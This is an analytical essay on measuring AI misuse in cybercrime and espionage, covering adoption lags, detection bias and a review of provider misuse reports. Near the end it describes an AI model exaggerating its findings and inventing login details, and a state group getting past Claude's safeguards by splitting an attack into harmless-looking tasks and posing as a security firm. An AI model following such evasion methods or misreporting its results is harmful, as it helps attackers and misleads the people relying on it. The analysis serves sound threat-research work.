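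The researchers assigned the nine communities to six stages of fraud. The early stages are technical capability, acquiring stolen data and sharing techniques. The later stages are forging identities, defrauding a bank, and extracting the money by laundering it. The researchers then searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of chatbots, deepfake programs and criminal products such as WormGPT.

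Only 1,102 posts and comments matched, or 0.30% of the total. Of these, 1,019 came after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches. The first match in the community about banks came in May 2024, 18 months after the release, and the first in the laundering community came in February 2025, after 27 months.

Sundriyal and colleagues suggest these two delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning defenders could get by watching the early stages. The numbers are too small to support that estimate, because the bank community had three AI mentions in total and the laundering community had five.

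If three mentions fell at random in the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, there would be about a 15% chance that none came in the first 18 months. The 18-month delay could easily be due to chance, given the low traffic. For five mentions with none in the first 27 months, the chance is only 0.2%. But all five were comments, and comments in the same thread tend to be about the same thing. If all five came from one conversation, the chance would be 29%.

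The evidence that AI came up less often in the late stages is stronger than the evidence that it arrived later. If AI had come up at the same rate as in the technique-sharing communities, the bank community would have had about 11 mentions and the laundering community about 19. Even so, a money launderer who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has no particular reason to mention it on a forum. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether they found a real limit on AI's usefulness, a delay, or a feature of how people talk in semi-public places.

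### What forum talk can show

Forum posts are good evidence of what people have heard of, ask for and complain about. They can show when a capability became known, and sometimes when people tried it. Prices can also show that somebody has turned a technique into a service. In 2023, one seller on the CrimeBB forums offered to make nude images of any woman for a dollar each.

Posts are much weaker evidence of what people actually do, because people boast about things they haven't done, and those with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret.

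Discussion can also decline for opposite reasons. On the CrimeBB forums, users talked less about criminal chatbots such as WormGPT after early 2024 because the chatbots had disappointed them. They also talked less about writing articles with AI, but the researchers think this was because the methods had begun to work and people had less to ask. Thread counts would look much the same in both cases, so the researchers had to read the threads to tell failure from success.

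### Four kinds of misuse, dated

The table below gives approximate dates for four kinds of misuse. "Wide use" means evidence that many unconnected people were doing it.

| Misuse | Demonstration | First documented misuse | Interval | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | November 2016 | Late 2017 | About 1 year | By 2019 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | April 2017 | March 2019 | About 2 years | Between 2023 and 2025 |
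| AI-developed exploits for unknown flaws | Late 2024 | By late 2026 | Up to 2 years | Not documented |
| Autonomous intrusion | February 2024 | September 2025 | 19 months | Possibly from September 2026 |

For sexual deepfakes, the demonstration was a research paper on swapping faces in photographs with neural networks, and the misuse followed about a year later on Reddit. By September 2019, the company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The misuse was detected almost immediately because the people responsible published the results themselves.

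In April 2017 the start-up Lyrebird demonstrated voice cloning with imitations of American politicians. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a call that seemed to come from his German boss. The company's insurer made the case public some five months later. Nobody published a recording, so the caller may have been a good human mimic, in which case the lag between demonstration and criminal use was longer than the 23 months these dates suggest. Wide use is hard to date because official counts combine different techniques. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with losses above $893 million, but these figures include fraud that did not involve cloned voices.

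The demonstration in the third row is from Google's Big Sleep project, whose AI agent found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Lukošiūtė and Swanda call it the first public example of its kind. The misuse is the AI-developed exploit that Google later found. Finding a flaw is only part of writing an exploit, so the demonstration date is a little early. Attackers can also exploit flaws that are already known. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit.

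For autonomous intrusion, researchers showed in February 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 could break into test websites unaided. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign, and it disclosed the campaign that November. Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the attack had been. The last date in the row is based on a rise in attacks using agentic frameworks, which British officials reported in late 2026.

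Averaging the four intervals and applying the result to the next capability would be a mistake, because each interval starts from a different kind of demonstration and each first case came to light in a different way: through public posts, a victim's insurer, a security team and a provider's logs. The dates also leave out capabilities that people demonstrated but nobody misused. The optimised adversarial images mentioned earlier had gone more than eleven years without a documented harmful use when Lukošiūtė and Swanda checked, and including such cases would make the typical lag much longer.

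### How far behind open-weight models are

Part of the lag is the time a capability takes to reach people in a form that no provider controls, and this can be measured fairly well. The usual method is to take the best open-weight model and find when a closed model first performed as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

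The gap grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If a new open-weight model came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the gap would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109. Figures taken on release day therefore understate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

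These numbers describe general ability. For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure is for short tasks that test particular skills, and the 7-month figure is for simulated attacks on a whole network. In those simulations, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier on cyber abilities, but one released six months earlier on overall abilities.

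*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found a somewhat larger gap for GLM-5.3. Its index differs from the British tests, so this isn't evidence that the gap has widened again. The size of the gap does matter for predicting when open-weight models will match the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026. A gap of 4 to 7 months would put that between August and November. Lee and Barry's estimate places GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed frontier in March or April, which is too close to the jump to tell whether it had caught up.

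The true gap may be larger than public tests suggest. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. The public benchmarks underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the testers ran the open-weight models through outside companies, which may have got worse results than the developers would. AISI also thinks its own tests slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

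Even an accurate estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models can differ from the adoption lag. Attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards can use its abilities on the day of release, so the gap can overstate how long they wait for access. It can also understate the wait, because the best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less.

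Cost may matter more to attackers than a few months' difference in ability. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one Claude run. Attackers who can try many targets may therefore be better off with the cheaper model, even if it is much less capable.

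### Drones and printed guns

Drones show how much a lag depends on where one starts counting. Aum Shinrikyo experimented with remote-controlled helicopters in the early 1990s but crashed them. Cheap, stable consumer quadcopters went on sale in about 2013. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq. Once the group had a reliable method, it scaled up within months to dozens of drone attacks a month. The lag was more than 20 years from the first attempt, or under four from the arrival of a product that worked.

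People could download plans for 3D-printed guns years before the designs produced useful weapons. When the American group Defense Distributed published plans for a printed pistol in May 2013, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, but the pistol was fragile and fired one shot at a time. In October 2019, a far-right attacker in Halle, Germany, used home-made guns, some with printed parts, that jammed repeatedly. A more reliable design appeared in 2020, and rebels in Myanmar fought with it after the 2021 military coup.

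Downloads in 2013 would have been a very poor guide to how many people would soon use printed guns. Most people who had the plans could buy a better weapon where they lived, so they had little to gain from printing one. The rebels in Myanmar had few other weapons, so even an inferior gun was worth the trouble. The technology was the same for both groups, but the lag differed because their alternatives did.

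Comparisons with drones and guns probably overstate the adoption lag for AI misuse. Drones and guns have to be bought or built one at a time, while a developer can improve a hosted model for every user overnight. But physical attacks that involve AI will still face many of the same delays.

### Why no single lag applies to everyone

The switching rule leads to different results for different people. Those who made the first sexual deepfakes had no income to lose and no established method to give up, which may be why that interval is the shortest of the four. A professional fraudster has both an income to lose and an established method. A state intelligence service can spend months learning, but it may avoid a monitored model if exposure would reveal an operation. Dolnik found that terrorist groups mostly improve the methods they already have.

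The typical adoption lag matters for fraud, but the shortest lag matters for an attack that would be catastrophic even if it happened only once. Suppose 50 groups each have an independent 5% chance of adopting a new capability within six months. The typical group will take years, but there is a 92% chance that at least one will adopt it in that time (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92). A study could therefore describe typical forum users accurately and still lead readers to underestimate how soon the fastest group will adopt the capability.

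The same people may also adopt the next model faster. Someone who first used a language model for crime in 2024 had to get an account, learn to write prompts and work out which tasks were worth handing over. By late 2026 many threat actors had done all of that, and some had software that let them swap one model for another. When a better model comes out, those with such software may only need to change a setting and check that their tools still work.

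## What a rise, a fall or a silence in the record shows

The record of observed misuse depends on the people looking for misuse as well as on the people committing it. For any period:

recorded cases = real cases × detection rate

Suppose a provider records 10 cases of some misuse in one year and 20 in the next. If it detected 10% of cases in both years, real misuse doubled from 100 cases to 200. If its detection rate rose from 10% to 20%, real misuse stayed at 100. If the rate rose to 40%, real misuse fell to 50. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025), which deals with reporting errors in general, notes that infinitely many combinations of a true count and an error rate fit the same reported count. An analyst needs information about detection to choose between them.

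### Where cases drop out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a public incident database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of cases get through each filter, 12% end up in the database. If the share getting through each filter rises to 80%, 26% end up there, so the record more than doubles without any change in the amount of harm.

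Recognising that AI played a part is probably one of the hardest steps in recording AI misuse. A bank can discover a fraud without ever learning that a chatbot wrote the messages, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that many attacks are never investigated deeply enough to find out. It also cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to the police. Even fewer cases become public. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of cyber incidents in general do, with the chance depending on the victim's revenue and industry and on the type of incident.

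Chance and habit affect what enters the record. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes an AI incident database that relies on people submitting news reports, almost all of them in English. One submitter said they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when the articles added nothing new or when time ran out.

Changes in these filters have changed the number of recorded cyber events before. After US states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches, the number of recorded breaches grew substantially, according to research cited in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025). Breaches may have become more common too, but the laws made companies report breaches they would otherwise have kept from customers and investors. The number can also fall for reasons unrelated to attackers. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database*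 finds candidate events by monitoring the world's news, and its news feed failed for about two weeks in June 2025. The university estimates that the database is missing 40 to 60 events from that month as a result.

Delays in discovery make almost any series seem to fall at the end. In a 2024 IBM survey, the average time to detect a data breach was more than 200 days. If breaches happen at a constant rate and the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 days, investigators will have found 84% of the breaches from a year ago but only about 7% of last month's.

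Trends are more trustworthy when reporting habits stay the same. Partly for this reason, *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) rates the trend from US state attorneys general as more reliable than the one from the most commonly used public dataset. AI providers publish misuse reports voluntarily and keep changing how they look for misuse, so it isn't safe to assume that their reporting habits stay the same.

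### Why more data can mean more bias

In a 2023 conference paper, Baram, Vićić and Gartzke examined whether collecting more cases solves what they called the "missingness" problem in data on cyber incidents. As Goldstein and Sastry summarise the argument, researchers never observe every incident, and if the secret ones differ from the public ones, adding more public ones can make the bias worse.

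Suppose criminals and governments each carry out 500 attacks in a year. Investigators record 20% of the criminal attacks, because extortionists have to announce themselves, and 2% of the government ones. The record contains 100 criminal attacks and 10 government attacks, so governments appear responsible for 9% of attacks when the true figure is 50%. The investigators then work harder with the same sources and record 40% of the criminal attacks, but still only 2% of the government ones. The record nearly doubles, and governments' apparent share falls to 5%.

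In 2021 two surveys estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and researchers could check the estimates against official records. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the larger survey typically had about 25,000 respondents and its estimates were off by 37% on average. The smaller one had about 2,700 respondents, whom its designers had chosen more carefully, and was off by 14%. The larger survey had narrower margins of error despite being less accurate.

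There are no official records of secret cyberattacks to check against, but there are clues about which ones are missing. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, measured how long attacks by or against the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States took to become public. He argued that the attacks still missing probably resemble the ones that took longest. If so, missing attacks are least likely to come from non-state groups or to be attempts to knock a system offline. Quiet theft of information by governments is much easier to miss. The inference is plausible, though attacks that never become public could differ even from those that took longest. Oppenheimer concludes that researchers may have mistaken secrecy for restraint, and anyone who infers from a lack of reports that governments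 aren't using AI for espionage could make the same mistake.

A new kind of source helps more than a larger amount of the old kind. In the invented example, a source that raised the detection of government attacks from 2% to 10% would add only 40 records, but it would raise the apparent share from 9% to 33%. Two sources can also provide a rough estimate of the total number of cases. If a provider finds 60 cases in its logs, outside investigators find 40, and 12 appear on both lists, then the provider found 30% of the investigators' cases. If it also found 30% of all cases, there were 200. This method works only if the two sources find cases independently. In practice, both are likely to find the careless users, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

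### A rise among banned accounts

The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity appear to show misuse getting worse quickly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year beginning March 2025 to 56% in the second half.

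The score is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the interface lets users automate |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added the components instead, to flag someone who had built working malware even without a known victim yet. The score therefore measures how concerning an account is, not whether an attack will succeed, so a rise in the share of medium-risk accounts doesn't mean that more attacks succeeded.

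The share above a threshold can also change a lot when scores change only a little. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about six points would raise the share from 33% to 56%. For comparison, the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network) scored nearly 10 points above the overall average.

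#### What could have caused it

Guru and colleagues think that people increasingly used Claude for operations inside networks they had already broken into. Some direct evidence supports this. Use of Claude to find user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But the most common techniques changed little, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. These shifts look small beside the rise of 23 percentage points in the share of riskier accounts.

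Better detection could also explain the rise, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed. To account for the whole rise, it would have to have made accounts of medium risk or higher about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones. For example, Anthropic might have caught and documented 20% of both groups in the first half, then 51% of the riskier group and 20% of the low-risk group in the second. That would be a big change in six months, but it is possible. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign around the middle of the study, and its investigators may have looked harder for similar activity afterwards.

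Leaving out accounts that lacked detail could also affect the record, because someone who spends hours working inside a victim's network leaves more detail than someone who asks for one piece of malware. The mix of accounts that qualified could change if investigators began writing fuller summaries or more users switched to long sessions.

One can calculate how much the selection could matter without guessing its cause. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the economist Charles Manski's bounds, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose the study covered half of all the relevant accounts in each period. The true share in the first half would then be between 17%, if every omitted account were low risk, and 67%, if every omitted account were riskier. For the second half, the range would be 28% to 78%. These ranges overlap, so the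 true share could have fallen. Without further assumptions, the study would need to cover about 82% of the relevant accounts in both periods to establish that the share rose. The bounds allow for extreme cases, and a fall seems unlikely, but they show how much the conclusion that the share rose depends on the omitted accounts being fairly similar to the included ones.

The score might also have risen because Claude improved. The score partly reflects how far the model could enable the requested harm, so the same person making the same request could score higher with a newer model. That would still be a real increase in danger, but not evidence that attackers had changed their behaviour. A move towards interfaces that make automation easier is a less convincing explanation, because Guru and colleagues found that accounts using only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only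 coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

A share can also rise because low-risk users leave. If 33 of 100 accounts are riskier and 41 of the other 67 disappear, the riskier share rises to 56%, even though the number of riskier accounts hasn't changed. Guru and colleagues write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but the increase they cite as evidence is a change in shares.

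The study provides good evidence that some people use Claude for dangerous work inside networks, moderate evidence that this became more common among the accounts Anthropic caught, and weak evidence about the rate of change among attackers in general. If Anthropic still has the logs, it could learn more by running its March 2026 detection methods on a random sample of accounts from a year earlier and investigating both sets to the same depth.

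Next year's figures will be harder to compare with these because Anthropic has updated its classifiers to find the kinds of accounts that scored highest. Those accounts will probably make up more of the record even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

#### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues also found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. Similarly, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this to AI now doing the technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

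That may well be right, but the measurements probably understate the link. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who types short, lazy instructions can look like a beginner. If half the variation in the grades were noise of this kind, the true correlation would be about 0.40. Selection could weaken the measured link further. Skilled attackers who hide well never enter the data, and those who get caught may be the careless ones or the ones who asked for little.

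Removing skill from the score left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but removing one component from a sum of many usually leaves the ranking similar. The result shows that the ranking doesn't depend on how Claude graded skill, but skill could still affect what attackers can do.

### What providers choose to publish

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* calls AI providers' misuse reports marketing, designed to show that a company noticed an abuse, stopped it and made it harder to repeat. Forrester still advises security teams to read them, because only the providers can see this evidence.

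Commercial interest can bias the reports in either direction. A company may emphasise what attackers did with its model to make it seem powerful, or emphasise that they gained nothing new to make it seem safe. Readers can give more weight to details a company would rather not advertise, such as Anthropic's finding that 80% of the accounts in its study misused Claude Code, its own coding product. Silence deserves less weight, since a company can usually choose not to publish embarrassing findings.

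Cybersecurity reporting has the same problem. *A tale of two cybers* compared what security firms publish with other evidence and argued that the firms concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims. Civil society organisations, which can't afford expensive protection, receive much less attention. A shortage of published reports of attacks on small charities is therefore poor evidence that attackers leave them alone.

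### When attackers move out of sight

A provider's record can also shrink because its most active misusers have gone elsewhere. Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models and providers detect 40% of them. If 60 then move to open-weight models, where investigators detect only 5%, the record will contain 16 attackers on hosted models and three on open-weight ones. The total falls from 40 to 19, although every attacker is still active.

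Criminals who leave AI providers' services for privately run models are unlikely to be typical. Those who can run a large model themselves and have reason to fear exposure gain more by leaving than beginners do. Beginners would then make up a growing share of the providers' records, and a reader could conclude that AI mostly attracts unskilled criminals.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that several other sources of evidence will weaken too. Criminals may move from open forums to private channels. Investigators can sometimes infer from logs that a machine carried out an attack, for instance because it acted faster than any person could, but an attacker could slow the machine to a human pace. Investigators occasionally find more direct evidence, as when Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private server and found the instructions and project files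 for Claude Code. Such finds are very informative, but they depend on the attacker making a mistake.

Evidence from victims' systems is especially useful because it doesn't disappear when the attacker changes models. If providers ban fewer attackers while victims report as many attacks as before, the more likely explanation is that providers are seeing less of the misuse. If both fall, the case for a real decline in misuse is stronger. The article also suggests honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to attract AI agents and study them. A network of decoys that stayed the same from year to year would have a nearly constant detection rate, at least until attackers learned to recognise it.

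### No events in *n* trials

When an event never appears in the record, statisticians can use the rule of three to work out how common it could still be. If the event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on *p*. Unless *n* is small, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

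If a provider thoroughly investigates 300 randomly chosen accounts and finds no attempts at some misuse, the upper bound on the share of accounts attempting it is 3/300, or 1%. The five people who got into Claude Mythos Preview were too few for this shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size, which would have given an upper bound of 60% instead of the correct 45%.

Records of AI misuse seldom satisfy the conditions for the rule. If the provider's investigators recognise only a fifth of attempts, the bound rises from 1% to 5%. If the 300 accounts belong to ten groups, and each group uses all its accounts in the same way, there are only ten trials and the bound is 26%.

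The probability also has to stay the same throughout, which adoption lags make unlikely. If 24 months pass without a certain kind of attack, treating each month as a trial gives an upper bound of about 12% a month. But attackers may have needed the first 20 months to turn a new capability into a working method. If the chance of an attack has been 30% a month since then, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing none in the last four months (0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.24). The current rate could easily be more than twice the calculated upper bound.

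Even when all the conditions hold, the bound applies only to the model and period for which no misuse was recorded. Applying it to the next model is still a projection.

### Updating on silence

Bayes' rule can account for lags and imperfect detection if one puts numbers on them. Suppose an analyst is initially 50% confident that a new tool is useful to attackers. If it is useful, the time until the first attacker adopts it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 18 months, and if it is useless, nobody adopts it. Assume for now that investigators detect any adoption immediately.

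After 12 months of silence, the chance that a useful tool would still have had no adopters is e<sup>−12/18</sup>, or 51%. A useless tool would certainly have had none. The analyst's confidence that the tool is useful should therefore fall to:

(0.5 × 0.51) / (0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 34%

If there is only a 50% chance that anyone ever detects the adoption, the probability of silence after 12 months is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 76%, even if the tool is useful.

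| Length of silence | Confidence if all adoption is detected | Confidence if half is ever detected |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| 12 months | 34% | 43% |
| 36 months | 12% | 36% |
| Indefinite | 0% | 33% |

If all adoption is detected, three years of silence is strong evidence that the tool is useless. If half of adoption goes undetected, the same silence lowers the analyst's probability that the tool is useful only from 50% to 36%, and further waiting can never lower it below 33%. The analyst would learn more from better detection than from another year of waiting.

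People who start with different levels of confidence can also reason correctly from the same silence and still disagree. Someone who was 90% confident that the tool was useful would still be 55% confident after 36 months of silence, even with full detection.

The exponential distribution is also a simplification, because it treats adoption as equally likely in every month. If nobody could adopt the tool in the first six months and the average stayed at 18 months, the analyst's confidence would be 38% after 12 months and 8% after 36. Early silence would therefore be weaker evidence than the table suggests, and late silence would be stronger evidence.

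### The argument from missing cybercrime

By 2025 some people were drawing a conclusion about AI in general from a silence of this kind. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about phishing, which hadn't noticeably increased after ChatGPT's release, was a careful version limited to one kind of crime. The broader argument runs as follows:

1. Criminals have had access to capable language models since late 2022.
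2. If these models were very useful for cybercrime, many criminals would be using them by now.
3. If many criminals were using them, there would be clear signs of it.
4. There are no clear signs of it.
5. So these models are not very useful for cybercrime.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

Access in 2022 has limited relevance because the models available then were much weaker than those of 2025, and the better ones came with safeguards. A criminal who tried an early chatbot and gave up had learned little about what its successors could do. Criminals might have had access to the most important capabilities for months instead of years.

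The premise about use doesn't account for adoption lags, which can be long for criminals who already have a profitable method. But others have little to lose by experimenting, so adoption lags are a better reason to doubt that use would be widespread than to doubt that there would be any.

The premise that AI misuse leaves clear signs is open to doubt because AI often leaves none. A phishing email written by a model looks like any other to the person who receives it. If AI mainly helps criminals do familiar things faster, investigators who look for novel attacks will miss its use.

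Whether the record was empty is also disputed, because OpenAI and Google had both reported routine use of AI by attackers. A sceptic would say those reports support the conclusion, but routine help can still be uplift.

These replies show that the argument from silence is not a proof, but silence still justifies a substantial change of mind. Suppose there is an 80% chance that criminals would use a very useful tool, and a 70% chance that their use would leave clear signs. Such a tool would then produce clear signs 56% of the time and silence 44% of the time. An analyst who was initially 50% confident that the models were very useful should be 31% confident after observing silence.

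### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can answer that lags and poor detection would explain away any absence of recorded misuse, however long. When two years pass without a recorded case, someone who predicted misuse can say the lag is three years, and after three years they can say criminals are hiding it. The same reasoning would protect a belief in any secret criminal practice, even one with no evidence behind it.

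The Bayesian example shows why this objection is serious. An analyst who commits to an average lag of 18 months lowers their estimate to 12% after three years of silence. One who decides at that point that the average must really be 60 months keeps it at 35%. The second analyst has learned nothing new about the tool and has changed the assumption only to protect the original belief.

The appeal to poor detection has a further weakness, because victims notice that their money has gone even though investigators may not know that a model wrote the email. If AI had made criminals several times as productive, total losses should have risen, even if nobody knew the cause. The overall phishing reports that Lukošiūtė and Swanda used were therefore stronger evidence than a lack of reports mentioning AI. They aren't decisive, since better defences could have hidden the effect, and criminals might have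 used AI to earn the same money in less time. Attacks that steal information without the victim noticing also wouldn't be included in the totals.

Neither side can settle the matter by putting the burden of proof on the other. Anyone who relies on a long lag or a low detection rate is making a factual claim, and should be willing to say what evidence would show it to be wrong.

### Making the lag explanation testable

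The most useful step is to state the expected lag for a particular misuse and a particular group of people before the waiting starts. Under the exponential distribution used above, someone who expects an average lag of 18 months must also expect a 95% chance of adoption within 54 months. If no case has appeared by then, and investigators would have detected one, the lag explanation has failed a fair test.

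A lag should also leave traces before the first successful case. If criminals are slowly adopting a useful tool, there should be questions about it, failed attempts, people selling easier versions, and some users who keep using it. If the tool is useless, interest should fade once people have tried it. The forum studies described earlier looked for such signs, though they couldn't see people who didn't post. If the switching rule is right, people with no profitable method to give up should adopt the tool before established criminals do.

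The detection rate has to be tested separately. A provider could have outsiders create 50 accounts that imitate a known kind of misuse, without telling its monitoring team, and count how many the team finds. If the team found 20, the estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 28% to 54%. Real attackers may hide better than the imitators, so this estimate is probably closer to an upper limit. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party was yet verifying whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Without such a test, people can assume a low detection rate if they think AI is useful to criminals, or a high one if they doubt it.

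With a stated lag and a measured detection rate, both sides could calculate in advance how much a period without recorded attacks, or a later wave of them, should change their views. Someone who said in 2025 that criminals needed more time, without saying how much, can't claim much credit for attacks in 2026, because that explanation would have fitted another quiet year just as well.

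## How conclusions about misuse have held up since 2019

AI companies have published conclusions about misuse since 2019, which is long enough to check some of the projections people made from them. If a company said it saw no misuse of a particular model in a particular year, later events can refute what readers inferred from that about other models and later years, but not the statement itself.

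### GPT-2 and the supposed false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the largest in November. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had used it that way.

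The decision to release the largest version of GPT-2 already involved a modest projection, because the evidence came from nine months of watching the smaller versions. That projection seems to have been right, since no wave of GPT-2 misuse came to light afterwards.

Many readers drew a broader conclusion, that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and that machine-written text was not much of a threat. OpenAI itself had written that misuse would become more likely if the output became more reliable and coherent, and that it could not know about every threat. Three years later it released ChatGPT, and by 2024 the owners of spam websites were filling them with machine-written pages. The finding about GPT-2 still stands, but the broader conclusion stopped holding once models wrote well enough.

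### What state hackers gained in 2024

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The hackers had looked up public information, translated documents, fixed code and drafted phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what people could do with non-AI tools. Microsoft added that the two companies had not identified significant attacks using the models they monitored closely.

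Both companies stated their scope, which was narrow. Microsoft already tracked all five groups, so the investigators were largely looking for known hackers' use of ChatGPT. They would have been less likely to find new hackers, and could not have found anyone who used a model on their own machine.

Google's January 2025 finding, which the press turned into headlines that AI was not a game changer, was based on similar evidence from Gemini. Google found that hackers were working more productively but had not yet developed novel capabilities. It also said, more generally, that current language models "on their own" were unlikely to give threat actors breakthrough capabilities, and that it expected the threat to change as hackers adopted newer models and agentic systems. The headlines left out "current" and "on their own". Those qualifications turned out to matter, because most of the attacks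 that later contradicted the headlines used agentic frameworks.

### November 2025: malware and espionage

The first counterexample came within about five months, in June 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware that APT28, a Russian state group, was using against Ukraine. Once on a victim's computer, the program prompted a language model to write commands for collecting documents and system information, then ran the commands it returned. Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

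Google described this program in November alongside four others. It classed two of the five as experimental. Attackers had used a third, which contained text meant to confuse AI-based security tools but did not call a model. The other two called a model during real attacks.

PROMPTFLUX, which sounded the most alarming, was among the experimental ones. Its developer wanted Gemini to keep rewriting its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. But the developer had switched off the self-rewriting function in the version Google described, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Anyone who heard only that malware could now rewrite itself would have thought attackers were further along than Google judged them to be.

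APT28's program was novel, but the model's help was modest, because a programmer could have written the same commands into the malware beforehand. It was no longer true that attackers had done nothing novel with AI, but the change probably made little difference to victims. Readers of OpenAI's findings had been wrong to infer that AI had little effect because attackers had done nothing new with it, and it would have been just as wrong to infer a large effect from the novelty of APT28's program.

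The change between January and November also came partly from where Google looked. The January finding concerned Gemini, whereas the November report covered threats more widely. APT28 had used Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, through the hosting site Hugging Face, so Google could have missed the case even with a perfect reading of Gemini's logs.

Eight days after Google's report, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign it had detected in September. A group that Anthropic confidently attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of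 the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign.

If people really did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns, provided nothing else limited them. The real gain was probably smaller. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so somebody had to check the results. Outside researchers also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to verify its account.

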